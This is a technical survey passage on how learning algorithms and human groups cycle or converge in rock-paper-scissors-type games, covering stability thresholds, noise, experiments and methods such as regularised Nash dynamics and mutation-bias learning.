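| T | η | Moves per update n | Standard deviation of each probability | Updates per revolution | Revolutions before a disturbance shrinks by a factor e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.21 | 108 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.07 | 108 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.21 | 1,088 | 11 |

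The value of 0.21 is only a rough guide, because the linear calculation breaks down for swings that large.

The swings in the first and last rows are the same size but look very different. In continuous time, a disturbance turns about nine times before it shrinks by a factor of e at T = 0.01, and only about once at T = 0.1. (The table gives slightly higher numbers because finite steps weaken the damping.) Each random error starts a small rotation, and errors that arrive in step with an existing rotation reinforce it. At T = 0.01 many errors can add up, so the play has a clear rhythm. At T = 0.1 rotations fade too soon for this, and the rhythm is irregular. Galla compared the predicted strength of each frequency with simulations for n = 1, 2, 3 and 10. Agreement was excellent once n was large enough for the approximation to hold, and even small samples were large enough.

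Ordinary Q-learners get noisier information because they see only their own rewards. For γ = 0, the same calculation with one estimate updated per round gives a standard deviation of 0.16 at T = 0.1 and η = 0.01. These learners forget a third as fast as Galla's, and tripling η to match that rate makes their variance twice that of Galla's learners.

Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, found noise-driven cycles under a different rule, which pulls each player towards an average of their own past strategies. The players learned matching pennies from a sample of each other's moves. They note that players who must rely on their own payoffs behave much the same, but noise affects them more.

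### Telling noise from a limit cycle

On a graph, a noisy spiral around a stable centre can look like the limit cycle that appears below the threshold temperature. Several tests can separate them:

- **Sample size.** A noise-driven cycle shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the players observe more moves per update. A limit cycle keeps its size.
- **Learning rate.** For learners who must update every round, cutting η to a quarter at the same temperature halves a noise-driven cycle. It only slows down a limit cycle that tie payoffs cause. A cycle that comes from overshooting disappears once η is below its limit.
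- **Where play spends its time.** Under noise, the most common states lie near the centre. On a limit cycle they form a ring, and the learners rarely visit the middle.

Noise can also worsen an existing instability. With T = 0 and β = 0.1, Galla's learners drifted to the edges of the triangle even with perfect information, because of the overshoot, and sampling made them drift faster. Players who start exactly at the centre stay there if they have perfect information, but if they see only one move per update, the first update raises X's distance from the centre, D_X, by 0.0033.

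Galla also measured how long learners take to leave a region around the centre. Exactly at the stability threshold, this time grows in proportion to n. It should grow much faster than n when the centre is stable, because larger samples make big deviations exponentially rare, and more slowly than n when the centre is unstable. Galla's text reverses these two cases, which looks like a slip.

For games with two actions, *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* reports that learning from one or two observations per update is largely similar to deterministic learning. Stronger noise blurs the boundaries between different kinds of motion.

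### Many learners at once

In a large population, each learner meets many opponents, so most of the sampling noise averages out. The stability condition also changes. If all learners face the same average mix and update all their estimates, they receive the same payoffs, so the difference between any two learners' estimates decays at rate T. The learners become alike, and the population follows the self-play equation. If ties have a negative payoff, the population therefore settles at any temperature, although two separate learners with the same payoffs might not.

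Learners who update only the chosen action do not become alike so easily, because each has tried a different sequence of actions. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020) therefore track the whole distribution of estimates. They treat the agents as a fluid moving through the space of possible estimates, with the learning rule setting the speed of flow at each point. This replaces thousands of linked equations with one, which described simulations of only 1,000 agents well. The approach requires all agents to use the same learning method and settings.

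*Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulates 10,000 Q-learners. In each round, one randomly chosen agent plays all the others and learns from its average payoff, while the others respond without learning. Each agent keeps a separate set of Q-values for each of its own possible previous actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, and −0.7, −1 or −2 for a loss.

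| Cost of a loss | Prediction for softmax self-play in continuous time | Simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | stable at any temperature | near equal shares, with small irregular bursts |
| 1 | stable at any positive temperature | clear oscillation that sometimes almost dies out |
| 2 | unstable below T = 0.167 | strong oscillation throughout |

These agents take the action with the highest estimate and choose at random 2 per cent of the time, rather than using softmax. Near the equilibrium, the three actions earn almost the same, so a tiny change in the estimates can reverse their order and switch an agent's choice completely, whereas a softmax learner would hardly react. The random choices also don't damp a disturbance the way forgetting does. These differences may explain the middle row, although the high learning rate of 0.9 and the memory of previous actions could also contribute.

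Zhang and colleagues' results are narrower than their claim that oscillation is ubiquitous in games whose only equilibrium is mixed. In rock-paper-scissors, the population settled when the payoff for a loss was −0.7. In the snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, oscillations faded as the equilibrium approached an even split. They became larger and slower as γ rose, and at γ = 0 noise hid them. Two softmax learners with two actions each converge in continuous time, so the snowdrift cycles can't come from the mechanism behind the limit cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

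Learning instead reduced oscillations in *Decoding species coexistence*, where three competing species learn how fast to move based on the number of prey and predators next to them. At a mobility where fixed-speed species oscillated strongly, the learning species fluctuated only slightly. But their learned rules were already fixed by then and could not keep adapting to each other, so the study leaves out the feedback that destabilises softmax learners.

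Finite populations can also slow a limit cycle. *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance* (2017) found that in rock-paper-scissors with rare mutations, the typical period grew as the reciprocal of the mutation rate, which the deterministic model did not reproduce. If a type dies out, the cycle stalls until a mutation brings that type back. Similarly, a softmax learner at low temperature can take a long time to retry an action with a low estimated value.

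### Groups of eight people

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) tested the theory on students in groups of eight. Each player faced the average mix of the whole group, so self-play is the relevant case. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mix would earn at that moment.

The groups played three games, all with an equilibrium of 25 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors. In the unstable game, a tie paid 60, a win 66 or 72, and a loss 0 or 30. In the stable game, a tie paid 36, a win 66 or 96, and a loss 24 or 30. A tie therefore paid 20 points more than the average of the win and loss payoffs in the unstable game, and 20 points less in the stable game. Softmax players should cycle in the unstable game at temperatures below about 5.6 points, but settle in the stable game at any temperature.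 The third game was the unstable one with the order of dominance reversed, so its cycles should run the other way.

Players changed their choices under four sets of rules. In two continuous treatments, they could change their mix at any time during a three-minute period. The change took effect at once in one treatment and gradually in the other, where moving from one pure action to another took ten seconds. In two discrete treatments, everyone chose simultaneously every nine seconds, from all mixes in one treatment and from only the three pure actions in the other. Six different groups played each combination tested.

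The rotation index below is 1 if every circuit runs anticlockwise and −1 if every circuit runs clockwise. The size is the average squared distance from the equilibrium.

| Treatment | Stable game: index | Stable game: size | Unstable game: index | Unstable game: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | 0.87 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.044 |
| Continuous, instant | 0.65 | 0.039 | 0.94 | 0.112 |
| Discrete, any mix | 0.38 (not significant) | 0.048 | 0.79 | 0.089 |
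| Discrete, pure actions | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.093 | 0.79 | 0.129 |

Cycles ran in the predicted direction, with an index of −0.93 in the reversed game. They were significantly larger in the unstable game under all four sets of rules. They were smaller than the Shapley polygon, whose size is 0.187, as softmax choice at a positive temperature implies. In the unstable games, average play was closer to the polygon's time average than to the Nash equilibrium. In theory, small disturbances rotate at the same speed in all three games, and the measured frequencies did not differ significantly between the stable and unstable games. With slow adjustment, a circuit took about 20 seconds.

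An earlier experiment by the same group, in 2010, used a four-action game of the kind Benaïm and colleagues proposed, in which randomly paired players chose simultaneously. Average play fitted the polygon slightly better than the equilibrium in the most favourable condition, but the data showed no cycles.

### Cycles around an equilibrium that should be stable

The theory failed mainly in the stable game, where the groups in both continuous treatments kept circling the equilibrium. Their cycles usually shrank from the first period to the last, but they levelled off at a distance of about 0.1.

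Cason and colleagues suggest that players adjust in steps that are too large. If each step closes a fraction s of the gap between the group's play and its softmax reply, then at a temperature of 5 points the stable game settles only if s is below 0.3. At 2 points, the limit is about 0.10. The same overshoot limits the learning rate of batch learners. This explanation fits the general pattern that cycles were larger in treatments where players moved faster or more in unison. But steps should have been small under slow adjustment, and the stable game still produced some of its clearest cycles there.

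Delay is another possible cause of the rotation. In the slow treatment, a player's mix moves by about 0.14 per second, so it would cover the remaining distance of 0.1 in less than a second. If the players reacted that late and moved together, they would overshoot by about the observed amount. Noise could also sustain the rotation, but it would have to be strong, because disturbances in this game should shrink by at least 90 per cent per revolution at any temperature.

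Random choice accounts for much of the distance in the last row of the table. If eight people each independently drew a pure action from the equilibrium mix, their average squared distance from equilibrium would be 0.625/8, or 0.078, compared with 0.093 in the stable game. The larger distance in that treatment is therefore weak evidence that larger steps cause larger cycles.

The indices in the table are corrected for two errors in how the original program counted circuits. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) found the errors in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, and Cason and colleagues confirmed them. Wang, Zhu and Xu also argue that cycles exist in the stable discrete treatments if one counts circuits around average play instead of the equilibrium. This makes the indices significant, at 0.41 for mixes and 0.14 for pure actions, but the argument is weak.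 They searched for a suitable point after seeing the data, and the index for mixes was already 0.38. For pure actions, their point has 40 per cent paper, while the players' average was 32 per cent.

### Later experiments with simultaneous choices

Larger experiments give better evidence of cycling when people choose simultaneously. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) recruited 360 students in 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group. A win paid *a*, a tie 1 and a loss 0, with five values of *a* each used for 12 groups. Under softmax self-play, the Nash equilibrium can be unstable only for *a* = 1.1, at temperatures below 0.15.

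| Payoff for a win, a | Equilibrium | Cycles per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | unstable at low temperature | 0.031 |
| 2 | stable at any positive temperature | 0.027 |
| 4 | stable | 0.031 |
| 9 | stable | 0.022 |
| 100 | stable | 0.018 |

All five frequencies are significantly above zero, and the cycles were slightly faster in the second half of the session, so they were not dying out. An average group completed one cycle every 30 to 55 rounds. Cycling alone is therefore no evidence that an equilibrium is unstable.

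The size of the deviations is more informative. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) had 30 groups of 12 play 100 rounds, with everyone playing everyone else in each round. They counted how many people would have to change their action to produce an even split of four, four and four. If everyone played independently and at random, this number would average 1.91, and 95 per cent of sessions would average between 1.70 and 2.11. With a = 1.1, nine of ten sessions were above this range. With a = 2 or a = 4, 19 of 20 were inside it and one was below.

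The groups at a = 1.1 were still farther from the equilibrium when the analysis covered only play after the first even split, so they had not simply failed to find it yet. People played the a = 2 game like the stable game. This is consistent with softmax, which makes the game stable at any positive temperature, whereas the replicator equation makes it neutrally stable. Among players who saw only their own payoff and the group's average, the popular action still rotated from rock to paper to scissors at all three values of a. Noise around a stable equilibrium would produce rotation without extra distance.

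Cason, Friedman and Hopkins ran a related test with price competition in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*. Prices stayed close to the equilibrium distribution when theory predicted stability and were too high when it did not. In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from such games. They divided the price range into 10 to 100 intervals, calculated the rotating disturbances that the replicator equation predicts at the equilibrium, and compared them with the observed flow between intervals. The fit was statistically significant in all 60 comparisons.

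The statistical significance is partly an artefact of the method. A finer grid produces more data points from the same players, up to 4,950 at 100 intervals, and the test treats them as independent. The results support the predicted pattern of rotation, but they do not show whether the equilibrium is stable, because the method uses the shape of each disturbance and does not measure whether it grows or shrinks.

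### How closely people resemble softmax learners

The experiments test the softmax model only indirectly, because none of them controls a player's temperature or learning rate. The data of Wang, Xu and Zhou clearly conflict with fixed values of these parameters. If both were fixed, the speed of rotation near the centre would be proportional to the payoff gap between winning and losing. Groups at a = 100 would then circle 50 times as fast as groups at a = 2, but they circled slightly more slowly. Softmax could still describe these players if their temperature rose in proportion to the stakes, but a threshold in points would then be of little use for predicting human play until someone had measured how people scale payoffs.

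People also use information that an independent learner lacks. Someone who loses with rock and learns only from that reward has no reason to prefer either of the other two actions. In the same experiment, players who lost at a = 2 or above tended to switch to the action that would have beaten the opponent's last move. Winners tended to repeat their action. A simple model with these response rates, taken from the data, gave cycle frequencies of 0.017 to 0.035, close to the observed ones. A model in which each player's choice depended only on their own last action predicted almost no cycling.

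Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, found a similar pattern in people playing against a computer that chose at random. After a loss, people tended to switch from rock to scissors, and after a draw from rock to paper. Both switches, like repeating a winning action, are the best reply to the opponent's previous move. A softmax learner that learns from what every action would have earned, as in Galla's model, behaves this way if its learning rate is high. But people also tended to continue the same kind of switch in the following round, which this model does not explain.

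*Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites an experiment in which the value of rewards affected how often people repeated a winning action but not how often they switched after a loss. A softmax learner, by contrast, has a single temperature that governs both responses.

Softmax also assumes that each choice is a fresh random draw, which people are poor at producing. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) measured the complexity of move sequences from nine players. No sequence scored above 84 against a random number generator, but a few did in 108 matches between people. Playing another person may make some players harder to predict, although nine participants are too few to show how common this is.

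## Payoffs under oscillation and the cost of suppressing it

Learners that circle the equilibrium may still earn more than they would at it. Each win in rock-paper-scissors cancels the opponent's loss, so only ties change the pair's total. In any round, the two players together expect to earn

(ε_X + ε_Y)·P,

where P is the probability of a tie. At the equilibrium P is 1/3. If the tie payoffs have a positive sum, the pair earns more than at the equilibrium whenever ties are more common than that, and if the sum is negative, whenever ties are rarer. In a zero-sum game the total is always zero.

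### What a cycle pays

In self-play, both players use the same mix, so P is the sum of the squared probabilities. This equals 1/3 + |d|², where d is the list of differences from 1/3, and each player expects to earn

ε/3 + ε|d|².

If ε is positive, the payoff anywhere away from the centre is higher than the Nash payoff of ε/3. Just below the threshold temperature T_c, the cycle's radius implies an average payoff of ε/3 + 4(T_c − T), so lowering the temperature by 0.001 raises the average payoff by 0.004.

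At low temperatures the learner plays almost pure strategies and nearly always ties with itself. It misses ties only while switching from one action to the next. If y is the probability of the new action during a switch, the chance of not tying is 2y(1 − y), and the new action's payoff is 1 + ε(2y − 1) higher than the old one's. Over the whole switch, the missed ties reduce the learner's payoff by ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) points. The learner keeps each action for ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))/T units of time, so the loss averages T per unit of time, and the cycle's average payoff is about ε − T.

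| Learners | Temperature | Average payoff per player | Payoff at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, ε = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.1 |
| Self-play, ε = 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| Two separate learners, ε = −0.3 | close to 0 | close to 0 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the players follow the tie-free cycle and so avoid the cost of ties.

Two separate learners also do at least as well as at the equilibrium, and this holds for each of them individually. With forgetting, the equation for X's distance from the centre is

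dD_X/dt = x·Ay − ε_X/3 − T_X·J_X.

D_X cannot fall below zero, so X's long-run average payoff is at least ε_X/3. If D_X stays bounded, X earns more than ε_X/3 by exactly T_X times the average of J_X, which is positive unless X is at the centre. The lower bound holds because the equal mix earns ε_X/3 against any opponent, and a learner that keeps track of what all three actions would have earned eventually does at least as well.

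### When oscillation hurts

The floor applies to long-run averages. On the tie-free cycle, X and Y take turns winning. With ε = −0.3, a learning rate of 0.001 and a very low temperature, each pair of actions lasts about 120 rounds, so each player in turn loses about 120 points and then wins them back. At the equilibrium, the total over 120 rounds has a standard deviation of only about 9 points. These swings are a risk for the player who is behind if that player can run out of money or the match might stop early.

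Departing from the equilibrium also lowers payoffs when ties have a negative payoff and the players move in step. In a population with a tie payoff of ε = −0.3, rotating swings of 10 percentage points around 1/3 lower everyone's payoff by 0.0045. The continuous-time equation damps such swings at any temperature, but noise or overshooting can sustain them.

For learners that update in finite steps without forgetting, the minimum payoff is lower by up to β/2 per round, the same amount that a forecasting opponent can gain. The loss can be serious in other games, such as the chaotic population games with closely aligned interests.

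Hussain and colleagues proved a related result for networks of players who meet in pairs. The players' combined long-run payoff is at least as high as at the equilibrium if their total regret per round tends to zero and their time-averaged strategies converge to the equilibrium. Regret is how much more a player could have earned by using the best fixed strategy throughout.

The proof compares each player's actual earnings with what that player's average mix would have earned. Vanishing regret means the average mix would not have done noticeably better. Payoffs are linear in each opponent's mix, so the average mix earns the same against the actual opponents as against their averages. These averages approach the equilibrium by the other condition, so the combined earnings are at least the equilibrium total.

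Under the theorem, one player can lose consistently while the others gain. This cannot happen in the equal-payoff version of rock-paper-scissors, because each player can guarantee the equilibrium payoff on their own.

Hussain and colleagues measured the combined payoff as they raised the temperature in a three-player matching game, a three-player version of Shapley's game and 35 random games with five or seven players and five actions each. In the first two games, learning went from cycling to converging, and the payoff fell. It also fell on average in the random games, though not in every one. These experiments do not isolate the effect of cycling, since a higher temperature also makes players choose low-payoff actions more often, which can lower payoffs even when learning does not cycle.

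### Exploration moves the equilibrium

Raising the temperature also moves the rest point when wins have different payoffs. In the earlier zero-sum game where a win with rock is worth 2, the Nash probabilities are 0.25 each for rock and scissors and 0.5 for paper.

At the rest point the payoff difference between two actions equals T times the difference between their log-probabilities. For this game that gives

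- rock = [1 + T·ln(paper/scissors)]/4
- scissors = [1 − T·ln(paper/rock)]/4
- paper = [2 − T·ln(rock/scissors)]/4

where each name stands for that action's probability. Solving these equations at two temperatures gives:

| | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.269 | 0.340 |
| Scissors | 0.235 | 0.217 |
| Paper | 0.497 | 0.444 |
| What an opponent's best reply earns | 0.034 | 0.123 |
| Highest stable learning rate, batch updates | 0.039 | 0.65 |

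The higher temperature allows a learning rate 16 times as high, but it makes the learner almost four times as exploitable. At both temperatures, the best reply is paper because the learner plays too much rock. At low temperatures, the best reply earns about 0.35T per round.

### Lowering the temperature over time

The simplest remedy is to start with a high temperature and lower it, so that the learners follow the rest point as it moves towards the Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a small disturbance shrinks at rate T per unit of time, so the total damping is the integral of T over time. If T falls in proportion to 1/t, this integral grows without limit and the disturbance eventually vanishes. If T starts at 0.1 and halves every 10 units of time, the integral is only 1.44, and nearly a quarter of the disturbance remains and keeps circling.

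Batch learners must also reduce their learning rate roughly in proportion to T², or they overshoot. In the biased game, the best learning rate at T = 0.1 is about 0.02, and a disturbance takes about 100 updates to fall to 37 per cent of its size. At T = 0.01, it takes about 10,000, so cutting the bias by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many updates.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, tested an entropy-like penalty on Leduc poker, a small poker variant. They reduced the penalty's strength exponentially from 1 to a final value between 0 and 1. They measured error by NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. A final value of 0.05 gave the lowest NashConv, 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier neural method. At low final values, learning sometimes diverged.

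If the game is not zero-sum, lowering the temperature too far can cancel the benefit of lowering it. Once T drops below roughly |ε_X + ε_Y|/6, the equilibrium becomes unstable again and the cycle returns.

### Moving the anchor

Forgetting pulls every learner towards the equal mix. Perolat and colleagues also replace that target with a reference strategy μ, the anchor. They subtract κ·log(xᵢ/μᵢ) from a player's reward for action i, where κ sets the strength of the pull, and add the opponent's corresponding penalty to keep the game zero-sum. If μ is the equal mix, this is ordinary forgetting at temperature κ.

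The method has two steps, which repeat:

1. Hold the anchor fixed and learn until play settles. In continuous time, the distance to the modified game's equilibrium shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least κ.
2. Move the anchor to the strategy just reached, and start again.

If the anchor is already at a Nash equilibrium where all actions have positive probability, all actions earn the same payoff and the pull vanishes, so the learner stays there. Otherwise, each repetition brings the learner closer to equilibrium. In the biased game with κ = 0.5, the sequence begins as follows, with distance measured as relative entropy from the Nash mix.

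| Anchor | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Distance | Best reply earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0.340 | 0.217 | 0.444 | 0.019 | 0.123 |
| After one reset | 0.277 | 0.205 | 0.519 | 0.0063 | 0.072 |
| After two resets | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.532 | 0.0022 | 0.053 |

Each reset divides the distance by about 1 + 0.5/κ², which is 3 here. A smaller κ reduces the number of resets, but each stage takes longer to settle.

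Perolat and colleagues proved that this sequence reaches a Nash equilibrium in any monotone game whose equilibria all give every action a positive probability, which includes zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. Unlike a falling temperature, κ never has to become small, so damping remains strong throughout. Strong damping may also help in games the theorem doesn't cover. In the symmetric game with ε = 0.3, for example, a linear calculation for self-play shows that small departures from equilibrium shrink at every reset for any κ between 0.1 and 1.7.

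The method is now known as regularised Nash dynamics. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) contrast it with magnetic mirror descent, which keeps its anchor fixed and is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium. The drawback of moving the anchor is having to choose κ and the time between resets. Perolat and colleagues reset the anchor every 75,000 steps in Leduc poker and blended the old anchor into the new one over the first half of each interval.

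### Mutation-bias learning

The anchor method assumes learners know or can estimate the payoffs of all their actions. The mutation-bias algorithm of Bauer and colleagues needs only the reward from the action played. It makes the same update as Cross learning, then moves each action's probability a fraction θM of the way towards its value in a fixed mixed strategy, where θ is the learning rate and M is the strength of the pull.

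Suppose a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 wins with rock, and that θ = 0.01 and M = 0.05. Adding 1 to all payoffs, so that none is negative, makes the win worth 2. Rock's probability rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.01, and the pull towards the equal mix then lowers it by 0.00008. The pull is much smaller than the effect of a single win, but wins and losses largely cancel over many rounds, while the pull is always towards the equal mix.

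Near the centre of the symmetric game, the pull damps disturbances at rate M, so M has the same stability thresholds as the temperature in continuous time. The pull also introduces a similar bias. In the biased game, a best reply earns about M/3 for small M.

Bauer and colleagues proved that over any finite period, the random learning process follows its continuous-time equation ever more closely as θ shrinks. In zero-sum games, the rest point moves towards the Nash equilibrium as M shrinks. With small enough M and θ, the learner therefore keeps returning to any chosen neighbourhood of that equilibrium, though it may leave between visits.

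Bauer and colleagues compared their direct mutation-bias algorithm with frequency-adjusted Q-learning and with WoLF-PHC, a method that adjusts its strategy faster when it is losing. A fourth algorithm applied the mutation pull to value estimates instead of probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, all four reached the equilibrium's neighbourhood after about 700,000 steps. With five actions, runs of frequency-adjusted Q-learning ended in different places. With nine, only the direct mutation-bias algorithm approached the equilibrium reliably, after about 900,000 steps. These differences may partly reflect the settings, since Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that other learning rates might improve the other algorithms' results.

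The guarantee does not hold for every game. In a three-player version of matching pennies, all four algorithms ended up near a periodic orbit. In that game, the equilibrium is also unstable in the continuous-time equation when the mutation is weak.

### Learning without a pull

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, dispense with the pull altogether. They use a rule from the 1950s, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics:

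dxᵢ/dt = kᵢ − xᵢ·(k₁ + k₂ + k₃),

where kᵢ is the amount by which action i's payoff exceeds the player's average payoff, or zero if it does not. In the earlier example with payoffs of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only rock has an excess, 0.14. Its probability rises at a rate of 0.07, while those of scissors and paper fall at 0.042 and 0.028.

The replicator equation multiplies an action's excess by its current probability, so a rare action grows slowly however well it pays. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule has no such factor, and a player takes up a good reply sooner. This is enough to turn circling into convergence in zero-sum games. When one strategy plays itself, the sum of the squared excesses, halved, is a quantity Γ that satisfies

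dΓ/dt = −2·(k₁ + k₂ + k₃)·Γ,

so it falls until no action has an excess. At that point the player is at a Nash equilibrium, with no bias. Convergence slows down on the way, because the rule moves the player less as the excesses shrink. The equation implies that after t units of time no action can earn more than 1/t above the average.

Noise reintroduces some bias. If all three actions have equal payoffs but the player's estimates contain random errors, some actions will appear to have an excess. These errors do not average out because the rule ignores apparent shortfalls. They push probability towards rarer actions, much like mutation with a strength comparable to the standard deviation of the errors. Zhang and Stella proved that play settles in a region around the equilibrium whose size depends on the noise.

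The tests compared the new rule with a method that moves its anchor periodically, using a biased rock-paper-scissors game in which one matchup counted 12 times as much as the other two. With fixed payoffs, the new rule converged faster and more smoothly, though the anchor method sometimes ended with a lower NashConv. The new rule had a clearer advantage when the large payoff moved to another matchup every 1,250 or 2,500 steps. No single setting of the anchor method worked well at every speed of change.

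### The price of settling down

Learners who see only their own rewards cannot make their actual strategies converge as fast as their average strategies can, whichever algorithm they use. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that if the actual strategies must converge in every zero-sum game, the gap to equilibrium cannot shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the number of rounds. For average strategies, the gap can shrink as one over the square root. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds for actual strategies and four times as many for average strategies.

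Rock-paper-scissors shows why. When Y plays the equilibrium mix, all of X's actions earn the same on average, so X's rewards contain no information about the payoffs. The closer Y gets to equilibrium, the more slowly X learns. Players who keep oscillating give each other better data. The bound assumes that players cannot see each other's actions. If they could, they would be able to estimate the payoff table directly and reach the faster rate.

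### A policy-gradient learner that left the equilibrium

Holeček and Lisý tested REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, on ordinary rock-paper-scissors without a neural network. They did this to justify choosing a different learning rule for NashDreamer, a system that trains game-playing agents on simulated play from a learned model. REINFORCE raises or lowers the log-odds of the action just played in proportion to the reward. It also receives a bonus for the entropy of its strategy, which acts here as a temperature.

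The experiments used bonuses of 0.0003, typical for single-agent tasks, and 0.2, typical for games, with ten random seeds. Players that started at the equilibrium always moved away from it, and the larger bonus only slowed them down.

This need not contradict the theorem that two softmax learners converge in a zero-sum game at any positive temperature, because the theorem applies to an averaged equation and REINFORCE departs from that equation in three ways.

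Players who start at the equilibrium never move in the averaged equation, but in the experiment actions are sampled, so the first win or loss moves them. With a small step size α and an entropy bonus τ, a linear calculation gives a long-run variance of 2α/(9τ) for each log-probability. At α = 0.01 and τ = 0.2, each action's probability has a standard deviation of about 0.035, so play stays near the equilibrium. With the same α and τ = 0.0003, the formula gives log-probabilities a standard deviation of 2.7, so play wanders over the whole triangle.

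Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, proved that when payoffs are noisy and learners forget nothing, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, in any game. Play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, so it does not converge in rock-paper-scissors, which has none. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, studied games in which a restoring force acts in every direction, as an entropy bonus provides near the centre. In these games, by contrast, noise and a constant learning rate keep play concentrated in a region around the equilibrium, though it leaves and returns indefinitely. The region grows with the noise.

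Even without sampling noise, the players overshoot unless the step size α is below 18τ/(1 + 3τ²). This limit is 3.2 at a bonus of τ = 0.2 and 0.0054 at τ = 0.0003, so a step size that is safe at the larger bonus can be far too large at the smaller one. If play at τ = 0.2 drifted to the edges without leveling off, the steps must have been large. At α = 1, sampling noise alone would give each probability a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the linear formula no longer applies.

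Forgetting in the averaged equation pulls harder on an action's log-probability as the action becomes rarer. But in REINFORCE, the bonus's average effect on an action's log-odds contains the action's probability as a factor, so it fades as that probability approaches zero. When Holeček and Lisý started both players at rock, those with the smaller bonus stayed there, although either could have won every round by switching to paper.
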